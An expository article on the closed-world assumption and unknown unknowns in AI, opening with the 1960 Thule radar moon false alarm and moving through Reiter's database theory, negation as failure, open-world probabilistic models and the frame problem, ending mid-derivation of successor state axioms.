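# Closed-world assumptions in symbolic AI and the problem of unknown unknowns

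## What is a closed world, and what is an unknown unknown?

The closed-world assumption is a rule for handling missing information in databases and artificial intelligence. A program that follows it treats a statement as false if it cannot derive that statement from the information it has. People read railway timetables in the same way. If the timetable shows no train at 3.15, they conclude that none leaves then. Under the alternative rule, the open-world assumption, the program treats a statement it cannot derive as unknown.

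The closed-world assumption keeps reasoning short, and it is nearly always right for a timetable. Problems arise when something that affects the outcome has no place in the program's description of the world. Researchers call that missing factor an unknown unknown. A false alarm at an American radar station in 1960 is a well-documented example.

### The moon at Thule

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the US Air Force issued its requirements for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a network of three radar stations that would give at least fifteen minutes' notice of a nuclear attack over the North Pole. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official study, the network had to work in all weather and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

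The station at Thule, in Greenland, was the first to begin operating, around the start of October 1960. Each of its four antennas was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper, and a computer would use the echoes to estimate its path and the area where it would land. Planners wanted a tracking radar to reduce false alarms, but budget limits had delayed it, so Thule had only its search radars.

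On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, through the upper one. At the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, the alarm went to level five, the highest.

A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from the edge of the search radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. The echo from the moon took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. A radar that matches each echo to a recent pulse will calculate much too short a distance for an echo that late.

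Accounts of the next few minutes differ. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) says the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a hurried conference at which common sense prevailed, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes accounts ranging from a calm check to panic.

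The official histories give a less dramatic account, which is probably the right one. Ray reports that the computer predicted no points of impact, and that NORAD staff therefore treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that the bomber command also thought the alarm was false. Neither history mentions the 99.9 per cent figure. According to the summary in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), too, people recognised the error quickly.

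Nobody disputes the cause, and no part had broken. The radars met every specification, and Time remarked that on this occasion "they worked too well". Everyone who wrote the specification knew that the moon rises, but according to Borning, none of them thought of the moon while writing it.

Engineers soon filtered out the moon's echoes. Electrical noise then set off alarms, which investigators traced to vehicles near the antennas and to signal generators that maintenance crews were using. Satellites and their fragments caused more alarms until a modification in July 1961 dealt with those too. The satellite alarms are the most surprising, because a satellite had prompted the Air Force to order the network, yet Ray lists only meteors and the atmosphere as sources of false alarms that the network had to reject.

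### Models, derivations and classifiers

Smith began with the Thule alarm to explain why a program can be correct and still do the wrong thing. He argues that before people write a program, they form a model of the problem, which describes some part of the world in a limited set of terms. A program that works out drug doses might represent a patient's weight, age and sex, but not the patient's taste in music. Models leave things out on purpose, because a description of everything would be too complex to act on. But the program's actions affect the real world, where the drug goes into an actual patient who has all the features the model omits.

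Smith distinguishes the relation between a program and its model from the relation between the model and the world. Mathematics covers the first well, and computer scientists of his day could prove, at least for small programs, that the code did what its specification required. Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of the second. The Thule software's model did not include the moon, so the alarm would have gone off even if the software had been proved correct.

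In logic-based AI, a model is a set of stored facts and rules, and a program applies the rules to derive further facts. Suppose the model contains the facts "Anna is the mother of Ben" and "Ben is the father of Clara", with the rules that mothers and fathers are parents and that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The program can derive that Anna is Clara's grandmother, but not that she is David's. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978, the program concludes that Anna is not David's grandmother, whereas under the open-world assumption it leaves the question open.

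A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the training data, a collection of examples that people have already labelled, so nobody writes its rules by hand. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier for judging the health of streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater invertebrates, and researchers trained a vision program to name the group from a photograph, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The tally of species then indicates which pollutants have been in the water.

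The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net in a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. Whatever a photograph shows, a classifier of this kind can only assign it one of 54 labels. A fixed list of labels therefore imposes a closed-world assumption as strictly as Reiter's rule does, even though the assumption is unstated.

### Known and unknown unknowns

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) defines two kinds of ignorance by what a system's model contains. A known unknown is something uncertain that the model represents. For example, a weather program cannot predict with certainty whether it will rain tomorrow, but it has a variable for rain and can assign it a probability. An unknown unknown is something that affects the outcome but that the model does not represent. Since the definition refers to the system's model, something can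 be an unknown unknown for a machine even when every person in the building knows about it, as was the case with the moon.

He also distinguishes unknown unknowns from ordinary errors in a model. If the Thule computer had held a wrong figure for a missile's speed, engineers could have found the mistake by comparing the figure with measurements, but that comparison is impossible when the model has no figure at all.

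Dietterich divides the history of AI into three periods on this basis. From 1958 to 1984, the period of the known knowns, researchers worked on theorem proving, chess and checkers, and planning in toy worlds of blocks where the program had complete information. In chess, the best move may be uncertain, but only because the program has not finished calculating.

The period of the known unknowns began around 1980 with problems such as medical diagnosis, where a program must use symptoms and test results to infer a disease that nobody can observe directly. Judea Pearl and his colleagues made probability theory practical for such problems. The modeller lists the uncertain variables and defines a probability for every combination of their values, and the program updates those probabilities as observations come in.

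A calculation with invented figures shows what this method does not address. A program has two lung diseases on its list, A, which accounts for 90 per cent of cases, and B, which accounts for 10 per cent. An X-ray shows a shadow that appears in 1 in 10,000 patients with A and 2 in 1,000 patients with B. The program multiplies each disease's share of cases by how often the shadow appears in it, getting 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for A and 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 for B. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.00029, which gives a probability of 69 per cent for B and 31 per cent for A.

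If the patient has a new disease, the output is the same, because the two listed diseases still share 100 per cent of the probability between them. The tiny sum suggested that something was wrong, since fewer than three patients in 10,000 should have such a shadow, but the division removed that evidence. A model can therefore handle uncertainty carefully among the possibilities it includes and still take no account of any others.

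Dietterich thought that his third period, that of the unknown unknowns, had only just begun. The name describes more a task than an achievement, since researchers were still trying to build systems that act robustly when something unmodelled turns up. He notes that AI researchers had recognized long before that nobody can list every condition on which an action depends, so his periods reflect where most of the effort went.

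### Four nested spaces

Calling the moon "unknown" still confuses what the machine could represent with what its designers knew. Dietterich separates these in his 2024 talk using four nested spaces. The innermost is the task, the range of problems the system has to deal with. The next is the modelled universe, everything the system's categories and features can represent. The third is the known universe, everything the designers know about. The outermost is the possible universe, which presumably has no bounds.

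In a narrow AI system, the modelled universe is no larger than the task. The insect classifier learned the features that tell 54 groups apart, and its training didn't require any others. Thule's moon was outside the modelled universe but well inside the known one, so a better design review could have caught the omission. Dietterich gives COVID-19 as an example of a novelty in chest X-rays. The disease was unknown in 2015, so no review that year could have put it on a diagnostic program's list.

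Foundation models are very large models that developers train on all the data they can find. Dietterich judges that their modelled universe is nearly identical to the known universe, but cautions that what they have learned may be unreliable. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel. A broadly trained model's data may not have included one, but the model should still have the right features to represent it and distinguish it from familiar objects.

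If so, the gap between what people know and what a machine can represent has shrunk a great deal, but machines are no closer to representing the possible universe. Thule is a reason for caution even about the first gap, because the designers could have represented the moon and left it out.

### Three kinds of gap

The kind of thing that is missing also matters. Automatic traffic lights often depend on metal detectors under the road to sense waiting cars. Suppose the wire to the north lane's detector breaks. The controller can represent "a car is waiting in the north lane", but it receives no signal, so it runs the lights as if the lane were empty. Here the model is missing a fact about things it already lists.

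A cyclist who pulls up may wait a long time because, as Smith observed, bicycles contain too little iron to trip the detectors. The wiring is sound, but the controller's model equates traffic with things that have about as much metal as a car, and it has no category for bicycles. As with the new disease and the Onewheel, the model lacks an object or a category.

Smith also saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the light for the cross-traffic turned green. The tractor had plenty of metal, but the lights allowed a set time for crossing, with no variable for a vehicle's speed. Giving the cross-traffic a green light was safe only if the junction was clear, and that condition was unwritten. This kind of gap is a missing variable, precondition or action. For example, a police officer who waves cars through a red light performs an action that the controller's model does not contain.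 For an automated car, Dietterich mentions a flat tyre and the loss of power steering, either of which changes how the vehicle responds to its controls.

The repairs take very different amounts of work. A missing fact requires a measurement. For a missing category, Dietterich's remedy is to collect training data on it and retrain the classifier, which he counts among the easy cases. For a new kind of hazard, engineers may have to redesign part of the system by defining new variables and adding sensors to measure them.

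The categories can overlap. The moon was an object of an unlisted kind, but one could equally say that the alarm relied on an unwritten precondition that only missiles pass through both fans. Which description fits depends on how the engineers would have written the model.

### Removing a gap or bounding it

The record at Thule is mixed evidence on whether engineers can remove such gaps, only bound them, or do neither. Every source of false alarms that Ray describes got a repair that held, which suggests that engineers may eventually fix them all. But each repair came only after a false alarm. Wright warns that some surprises may be so rare that they have not happened yet, and counting past repairs does not show how many of those remain.

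A more modest aim is to bound a gap, which means leaving it open and trying to show that the chance or size of harm stays below some limit. The protection that worked on 5 October 1960 was closer to this. NORAD's staff needed a further sign of an attack, a predicted point of impact, and none came, so they did not need to have thought of the moon.

That protection also depended on conditions. Borning credits human judgement and the requirement for confirmation from an independent system with keeping later false alerts in 1979 and 1980 harmless, but he doubts that officers would dismiss a warning so readily during a war or a time of great tension. If every bound depends on such conditions, it is only as reliable as the list of conditions someone has drawn up, and that list can also be incomplete.

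## When may a program treat what it cannot prove as false?

Raymond Reiter presented the closed-world assumption at a workshop on logic and databases in Toulouse in November 1977, and the paper was published in a book in 1978. He treats a database as a set of logical statements. Some are facts about named things, such as "Air Canada flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver", and others are general rules, such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". The simplest facts, called ground atoms, apply one relation to named things and contain no variables or "not".

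Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined the assumption as an addition to the database. For every ground atom that a program cannot derive, it adds the negation of that atom. In symbols, a database DB becomes

DB ∪ {¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t)}

where P is any relation, t is any list of named things, ¬ means "not", and DB ⊬ P(t) means that P(t) cannot be derived from DB. The program then answers questions from the enlarged set.

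His example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database contains four facts about who teaches whom. There are twelve possible pairs, so the closed-world assumption adds eight negative facts.

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | teaches | teaches | assumed not to |
| b | assumed not to | teaches | assumed not to |
| c | assumed not to | assumed not to | teaches |
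| d | assumed not to | assumed not to | assumed not to |

Now someone asks who does not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, the program returns nobody, because the four stated facts don't rule out that c or d also teaches B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns c and d, which is almost certainly the answer the person wanted.

Leaving out negative facts saves a lot of storage. A school with 50 teachers and 1,000 students has 50,000 possible teacher-student pairs. If each student has eight teachers, the school can store 8,000 positive facts and omit 42,000 negative ones. The program doesn't have to write out the negative facts to answer questions, either. Reiter proved that, as long as adding them to the database would create no contradictions, a program can break a closed-world question into simple positive look-ups and combine the results. To find who does not teach B, it looks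 up who does and removes them from the list of teachers.

### Total knowledge

Leaving out negative facts is safe only if the database has no gaps. Reiter stated that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school's clerk is unsure whether a teaches C and leaves the pair out, the program will treat it as false, just as it does every other missing pair.

Reiter thought most applications met the condition, and gave an airline's database as an example. If he found no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, he would conclude that the flight did not connect them. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) adds university enrolment, where nobody becomes a student without formally signing up. In both cases the record helps make the fact true, since an airline creates a flight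 partly by scheduling it. The assumption is much riskier for things that exist whether or not anyone records them, such as diseases or objects in the sky.

### Contradictions and Horn clauses

Treating what cannot be proved as false can make even an accurate database contradict itself if it contains an "or". Suppose it contains only "P(a) or P(b)". The program cannot derive either one on its own, so it adds both "not P(a)" and "not P(b)", which together contradict the original statement.

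Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas (1984), in *Logic and Databases*, give the example of a database which states that Felix is a cat and that every cat is black or white. The program cannot prove that Felix is black or that he is white, so it concludes that he is neither, which contradicts the rule. This is worse than a single wrong answer, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

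Reiter proved that a consistent database of Horn clauses stays consistent when the program adds the closed-world negations. A clause is a set of statements joined by "or", each an atom or the negation of one. It is a Horn clause if at most one of them is positive. Horn clauses cover facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions of the form "not both A and B". "Every cat is black or white" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive conclusions.

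Suppose we start with the stated facts, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and treat the resulting atoms as true and all others as false. Every rule then holds, because whenever its conditions are true, the procedure has already added its conclusion. The prohibitions also hold, unless the database was inconsistent from the start. Logicians call this smallest set of true atoms the minimal model. Felix's database has two minimal models, one with a black cat and one with a white cat, so neither colour can be proved and the closed-world assumption treats both as false.

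The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some databases outside the Horn class are also safe. Reiter knew of no exact description of all the safe ones.

The theorem still applies if a clerk forgets to enter a flight, because the airline's database remains a consistent set of Horn clauses, but the program will wrongly report that the flight does not exist. Checking for contradictions cannot reveal the mistake. In Smith's terms, the theorem covers the relation between a program and its model, while the condition of total knowledge concerns the relation between the model and the world.

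### Negation as failure

Reiter's definition depends on what a program could derive in principle, but a working program has to search for derivations and eventually stop. Working programs, such as those written in the programming language Prolog, infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analyses this rule.

The two rules differ when a search never ends. Suppose a database contains only "Ben is invited if Clara is invited" and "Clara is invited if Ben is invited". Neither invitation can be derived, so both are false under Reiter's definition. A simple Prolog program trying to prove that Ben is invited will check Clara, then Ben, then Clara again, and never give an answer. Logicians often call the practical rule negation as *finite* failure because it applies only when the search ends without finding a proof.

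Clark justified the rule by describing a "completed" database that the programmer leaves implicit. For example, a program might contain two rules, that x is a parent of y if x is y's mother, and that x is a parent of y if x is y's father. The completed database replaces them with a single statement, that x is a parent of y *if and only if* x is y's mother or father. Clark showed that any negative fact a program infers by failure also follows from the completed database by ordinary logic. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, so the two methods yield the same negative facts for those programs.

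The completed definition makes it easier to see where the assumption enters. If a programmer writes down two ways of being a parent, the completed definition rules out a third, even if the programmer didn't intend that. If adoption is another way to become a parent, each rule is still correct, but the completed definition is wrong. Reiter later used a similar "only if" step in his successor state axioms, which deal with facts that change over time.

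The guarantees weaken when the conditions of a rule may contain "not". The survey *Logic Programming and Negation* points out that the completed database can then be inconsistent. For example, the rule "the barber shaves himself if he does not shave himself" is consistent on its own and implies that he shaves himself. In the completed version, he shaves himself if and only if he does not, which is impossible.

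With negation as failure, a new fact can also overturn an earlier conclusion. This never happens in standard logic, because the old proof still works. But if the airline adds flight 103 to Toulouse, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that there was no such flight. Researchers call this non-monotonic reasoning. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) considered the closed-world assumption by far the hardest of the standard database assumptions to formalize, and thought that John McCarthy's method of circumscription seemed to capture it.

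### Minker's generalised version

In 1982 Jack Minker proposed a weaker assumption, the generalised closed-world assumption, which leaves Felix's colour open. It lets a program conclude "not P" only if P plays no essential part in any "or" statement the program can prove. More exactly, as Gallaire and colleagues define it, the program may add "not P" if there is no clause C, made up only of positive atoms, for which it can prove "P or C" but not C alone. C may be empty, so the program may not add "not P" if it can prove P itself.

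The program can prove that Felix is black or white, but not that he is white, so it may not conclude that he isn't black. By the same argument, it may not conclude that he isn't white. If the database also has a category for dogs, and nothing in it suggests that Felix might be one, the program can still conclude that he is not a dog. Put another way, the rule is that an atom is false if it is false in every minimal model.

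The extra care makes computation harder. Gallaire and colleagues wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet shown the method to be efficient enough for direct practical use with general rules.

The program can also handle a record such as "somebody has the key". If the staff list contains only a and b, the program treats the record as "a has the key or b has the key", and it does not conclude that a lacks it. But this works only if the person with the key is on the staff list. If a visitor has it, the program is wrong to infer that a or b does, because it has assumed that the list includes everyone who could have the key.

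### Closing the facts and closing the list of objects

Reiter's 1981 abstract separates three assumptions that databases usually make together. The closed-world assumption concerns facts. The domain closure assumption is that no individuals exist besides those in the database. The unique name assumption is that different names refer to different individuals.

Gallaire and colleagues illustrate all three assumptions with one example. A database lists Jean and Paul as full professors, André as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor. Someone asks who is not a full professor, and the program answers "Pierre and André". Domain closure limits the search to these four people. The unique name assumption ensures that Pierre is not Jean or Paul under another name. The program needs both before it can use the closed-world assumption to conclude that Pierre and André are not full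 professors.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) gives an even smaller example, in which a system has two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. With a closed list of objects and unique names, Bill has exactly two children. Without those assumptions, he could have any number from one upwards, since William and Junior could be the same person and Bill could have other children.

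So a program can allow for unknown facts without allowing for unknown objects. Even a program that allows for both still has a fixed vocabulary. If a flight database has no relation for cancellations, nobody can state in it that a flight is cancelled, so the cancellation can't even be an unknown fact there. In the traffic-light examples, the broken detector was a missing fact and the bicycle was a missing category. The repairs that researchers have proposed for the closed-world assumption differ in whether they allow for unknown facts, unknown objects or missing vocabulary.

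### Open-world languages and completeness statements

The most direct fix is to drop the closed-world assumption, as OWL, the standard language for describing categories and relations on the web, does. OWL also drops the domain-closure and unique-name assumptions, so unlisted individuals may exist, and two names may refer to the same thing unless an author declares them different.

The drawback of the open-world assumption is that a program can rarely conclude that a statement is false. Razniewski and colleagues consider knowledge bases, very large collections of facts that people and programs compile largely from the web. These mostly contain positive statements. If someone asks for winners of the Nobel Peace Prize who were not US citizens, an open-world program has to return an empty list, because any winner's US citizenship might be missing from the records. People can add negative statements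 or rules that imply them, but there are far too many true negative statements to write down.

A compromise is to apply the closed-world assumption to only some parts of the database. A database author can state that a particular list is complete, for example that it contains everyone whom Marie Curie advised. In the survey's sample database, that list names eight people and Louis de Broglie is not among them, so the program can conclude that she did not advise him. It can still treat the list of her citizenships as possibly incomplete. An author can also state how many items a list should contain. If Curie won 37 awards and the database contains two, the program can calculate that it has about 5 per cent of them and should not infer anything from an award's absence.

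People cannot check every list by hand, so some systems guess which ones are complete. One common guess is that if a database gives at least one value for a property, it gives them all. This guess fails for the sample entry for Curie, which lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenships. A program using it would conclude that she was never a French citizen.

Better methods combine several clues, such as whether a person is famous and whether the list has stopped growing. In tests on ten properties in two large knowledge bases, a combined method scored between 90 and 100 per cent on a measure that balances false alarms against misses, except on spouses, where it remained hard to predict whether someone had had more than the database listed.

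These methods replace one sweeping assumption with many small ones that people can check separately. Each is still a closed-world assumption about its own list, so a mistaken completeness statement causes the same errors there as Reiter's rule would. For some properties, completeness is also poorly defined, because nobody can say what the full list would contain. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk and eating chocolate count too.

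### Probabilities for missing facts

Some databases attach a probability to each fact, usually because a program extracted the facts from text and might have made errors. In the standard version, every missing fact has probability zero, which is the closed-world assumption in numerical form. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, argue that this contradicts how people build such databases, because the programs find many uncertain facts and discard those whose probability is below some threshold. In NELL, a knowledge base built by a program that continually extracts facts from the web, 99 per cent of the stored facts had a probability above 0.91.

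A program cannot store a probability for every possible fact. In a world of seven billion people, storing one for every pair who might be siblings would take 196 exabytes, about a hundred times the estimate of Google's capacity that Ceylan and colleagues cite.

Their alternative is to give each missing fact a probability somewhere between zero and a chosen limit, λ (lambda). An answer then becomes an interval. Their sample database gives a probability of 0.9 that Will Smith appeared in the film *Ali* and 0.6 that Jada Pinkett Smith did, and it has no entry for the two as a couple. Take λ to be 0.3, and ask whether they were a couple who both appeared in *Ali*. The model treats the facts as independent, so the program multiplies their probabilities:

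- lowest value: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 = 0
- highest value: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162

When the same question is asked about Billy Bob Thornton and Jennifer Aniston, all three facts are missing, so the highest value is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The standard database gives zero for both this pair and the Smiths. The intervals reflect the stronger evidence for the Smiths without ruling out either pair.

For questions without "not", the program finds the lower limit by setting every missing fact to zero and the upper limit by setting every missing fact to λ. It doesn't have to list all those facts, because objects the database contains nothing about are interchangeable. The program can calculate the result for one of them and raise it to the power of the number of such objects. Ceylan and colleagues proved that if a program can answer a question of this kind in time proportional to the size of an ordinary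 probabilistic database, it can also do so in the open version.

Negation removes this advantage, because raising the probability of a missing fact may make one part of a question more likely and another less likely. The program then has to look for the best combination of values. Some questions that are easy in the closed version become NP-complete, so no known method answers every case quickly.

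The intervals can also be too wide to help. Suppose someone asks whether Thornton and Aniston were a couple who appeared together in *any* film, and the database lists 50 films but records neither actor in them. The upper limit rises from 0.027 to about 0.30, just because there are more films. Ceylan and colleagues regard tighter limits as a key challenge and suggest, for example, restricting the average probability of the missing facts.

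The choice of λ is a further assumption. A threshold is a sound limit for facts the system considered and discarded, but it is much less clear why it should apply to a fact the system never came across, which might be certain. The method also still uses a fixed, finite list of objects. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) extends the idea to infinitely many possible facts by assigning independent probabilities to the new ones, but those facts still use the relations the designer chose.

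### Unknown numbers of objects

To allow for objects missing from its list, a program needs a model in which the number of objects is uncertain. Researchers call these open-universe probability models. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, a language for writing them. A BLOG model describes a random process that first determines how many objects there are and then their properties.

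Russell illustrates this with burglar alarms that earthquakes can also set off. Suppose there are up to three geological fault regions, each with zero to four houses, and all the numbers are equally likely. The model draws the number of regions and then the number of houses in each. It then determines which regions have earthquakes, which houses have burglaries and which alarms ring. Even this small model allows 317,680,374 possible worlds, each with its own probability. When someone reports which alarms rang, the program updates the probabilities, including those for how many houses exist.

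The designer doesn't need to set a maximum number of objects. A Poisson distribution, for instance, gives some probability to every whole number, however large. Milch and colleagues showed that if a model's dependencies contain no cycles, it defines exactly one probability distribution, even when the number of objects has no bound.

The approach has done well at monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This requires detecting underground explosions among the world's earthquakes, without knowing in advance how many seismic events will occur each day. A system called NET-VISA infers the events from signals at a network of stations, although about 90 per cent of the signals are false alarms. According to Russell, the United Nations' existing automated bulletin missed 27.4 per cent of the 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4 in 2009, while NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent. NET-VISA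 needed a specially written inference method because general methods for such models were still too slow.

*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) describes a way to allow for objects missing from a database that takes less computation. It adds a few unnamed objects to those in the database and uses them as stand-ins for anything unlisted. The number to add depends on how deeply the rules nest phrases such as "for every" and "there is". If the most deeply nested rule has three such phrases, one inside another, three stand-ins are enough for the method.

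Open-universe models still have a fixed list of *kinds* of object. Russell compares their reasoning with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence from the motion of Uranus before anyone had identified it, but they already had the concept of a planet. Russell's radar-tracking model can likewise infer an unknown number of aircraft from radar echoes, and it allows for false alarms. If the engineers at Thule had written such a model for missiles and left out the moon, their computer would have had to attribute the moon's echoes to missiles or false alarms.

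## How can a program know what an action leaves unchanged?

The databases in the last section describe a world that doesn't change while a program answers questions about it. A program that plans actions also has to work out what will be true after each one. Researchers in logic-based AI found it fairly easy to write down what an action is meant to change, but they spent more than twenty years on how to deal with everything it leaves unchanged.

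### The vanishing telephone

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a plan would achieve its goal. In their notation, the situation calculus, performing an action in one situation leads to another. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as a block's location.

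One of their examples is a plan for getting into conversation with someone by looking up their number and dialling it. The first premises are that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and that the other person is at home and in the book. The others are that anyone who looks up a listed person then knows the number, and that anyone with a telephone who dials the number of a person at home gets into conversation with them.

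The conclusion doesn't follow. The premises state that the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home *before* the caller opens the book, but they don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact, and they admitted the addition was "quite ad hoc".

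A frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, a designer might have to write *mn* frame axioms, and named this difficulty the frame problem.

Suppose a household robot has 10 actions and 30 fluents, such as the positions of objects, their colours and whether the doors are open. That makes 300 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, the designer has to describe 20 changes and 280 non-changes. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number of frame axioms at about twice the number of pairs, or about 600 for this robot, because each pair needs one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. If the designer then teaches the robot to switch on a radio, the new action could need up to 60 more axioms, nearly all of them about fluents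 unrelated to the radio.

### Assuming that nothing else changes

People seem to manage with the single rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this persistence default the common sense law of inertia.

In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), Reiter stated the rule formally and connected it to the closed-world assumption. Suppose a robot paints a box blue and a program has to decide whether a nearby cube is still in its place. The program tries to prove that the cube is *not* there. If it fails, it concludes that the cube hasn't moved. Reiter called this "in some sense a dual" of the closed-world rule, which takes a fact to be false if the program cannot prove it. The persistence default takes a fact to be still true if the program cannot prove that it has become false.

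Classical logic cannot express the default that an action leaves things unchanged unless stated otherwise, because adding information never invalidates an earlier conclusion. Suppose a designer writes a rule that moving an object does not change its colour. The program derives that a red chair is still red after the robot moves it. If the designer later adds an exception for objects moved into a pot of paint, the original rule still applies. The program can then prove that a red chair moved into blue paint is both red and not red.

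The designer could add "unless the destination is a pot of paint" to the rule, but would have to rewrite it again for the next exception. The program would also have to prove that none of the exceptions applied before it could use the rule. A useful default has to apply before anyone has thought of the exceptions and stop applying when one turns up, so using it is a form of non-monotonic reasoning.

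### The gun that unloads itself

In the 1980s, McCarthy proposed stating the default as a rule that every fact persists through every event unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event in that situation. The program then assumes as few abnormalities as it can. More exactly, it considers only the minimal models, in which removing any abnormality would break an axiom, and concludes whatever is true in all of them.

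Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on a very short story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. There are four axioms:

1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the fact "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
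4. Every fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it.

Everyone expects the person to die. But the axioms have two minimal models.

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive" ends at the shot | "loaded" ends during the wait |

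In the unintended model, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. Axiom 3 then doesn't apply, because the gun is not loaded when someone shoots, and the person stays alive as normal. Each model has exactly one abnormality, which cannot be removed, so both are minimal. The two models disagree about whether the person dies, just as the two minimal models for Felix the cat disagreed about whether he was black or white, so the program cannot conclude that the person dies.

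The abnormality at the shot has a cause, which axiom 3 describes. The abnormality during the wait has no cause, but minimisation gives both the same weight. Hanks and McDermott reached the intended model by starting with the loading and working forwards, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happened unless an axiom required it. Working backwards can produce the other model. If the shot was normal, the person survived, so the gun was not loaded. It must then have become unloaded during the wait, the only step between the loading and the shot.

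Hanks and McDermott concluded that the non-monotonic logics they had considered were inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz argues in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this conclusion was too strong. When Hanks and McDermott restated the story in Reiter's default logic, they kept McCarthy's abnormalities instead of using the persistence default that Reiter had proposed. By 1987 nobody had tried that default on a specific example, and researchers generally assumed that the Yale result ruled it out too.

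In the same year, researchers discovered that Prolog rules that use negation as failure correspond to Reiter's defaults. So existing software could already run a form of the persistence default. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and Bob enters. Under one rule, a person who was in the room before is still in it afterwards unless the program can show that they are out of it. When asked who is in the room at the end, Prolog returns both Bob and Alice.

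Rules in this form also give the correct result for the shooting story, because a program can apply them only from conditions to conclusions. The program treats the gun as unloaded after the wait only if some rule produces that result, and none does. McCarthy's axioms were ordinary implications, which also allow a program to reason backwards from the person's survival to an unloaded gun.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

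Reiter published a different solution in 1991 that works in classical logic. It builds on a proposal by several researchers that a designer should write down what could explain a change. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) gives the example that if a wall's colour has changed, somebody painted or wallpapered it. So if nobody did either, the colour is the same as before. This one statement about causes replaces a separate frame axiom for every action that has no effect on walls.

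Reiter showed how to produce such statements mechanically from a description of what actions do. Brachman and Levesque work through the method for the fluent Broken. In their notation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The designer starts with three effect axioms:

- If x is fragile, it is broken after a robot drops it.
- If x is next to a bomb, it is broken after the bomb explodes.
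- After a robot repairs x, it is not broken.

The next step collects everything that can make x broken into one condition, P, and everything that can make it unbroken into another, N:

P(x, a, s): a is the action of dropping x and x is fragile, or a is the explosion of a bomb that is next to x in s

N(x, a, s): a is the action of repairing x

The three effect axioms then become two, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

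P(x, a, s) → Broken(x, do(a, s))

N(x, a, s) → ¬Broken(x, do(a, s))

So far the designer has only rearranged the original information. The important step comes next, when the designer assumes that P and N cover *all* the ways in which an action can change whether x is broken. If x was intact and is now broken, P must have been true, and if x was broken and is now intact, N must have been true. With ∧ for "and", this gives two more axioms:

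¬Broken(x, s) ∧ Broken(x, do(a, s)) → P(x, a, s)

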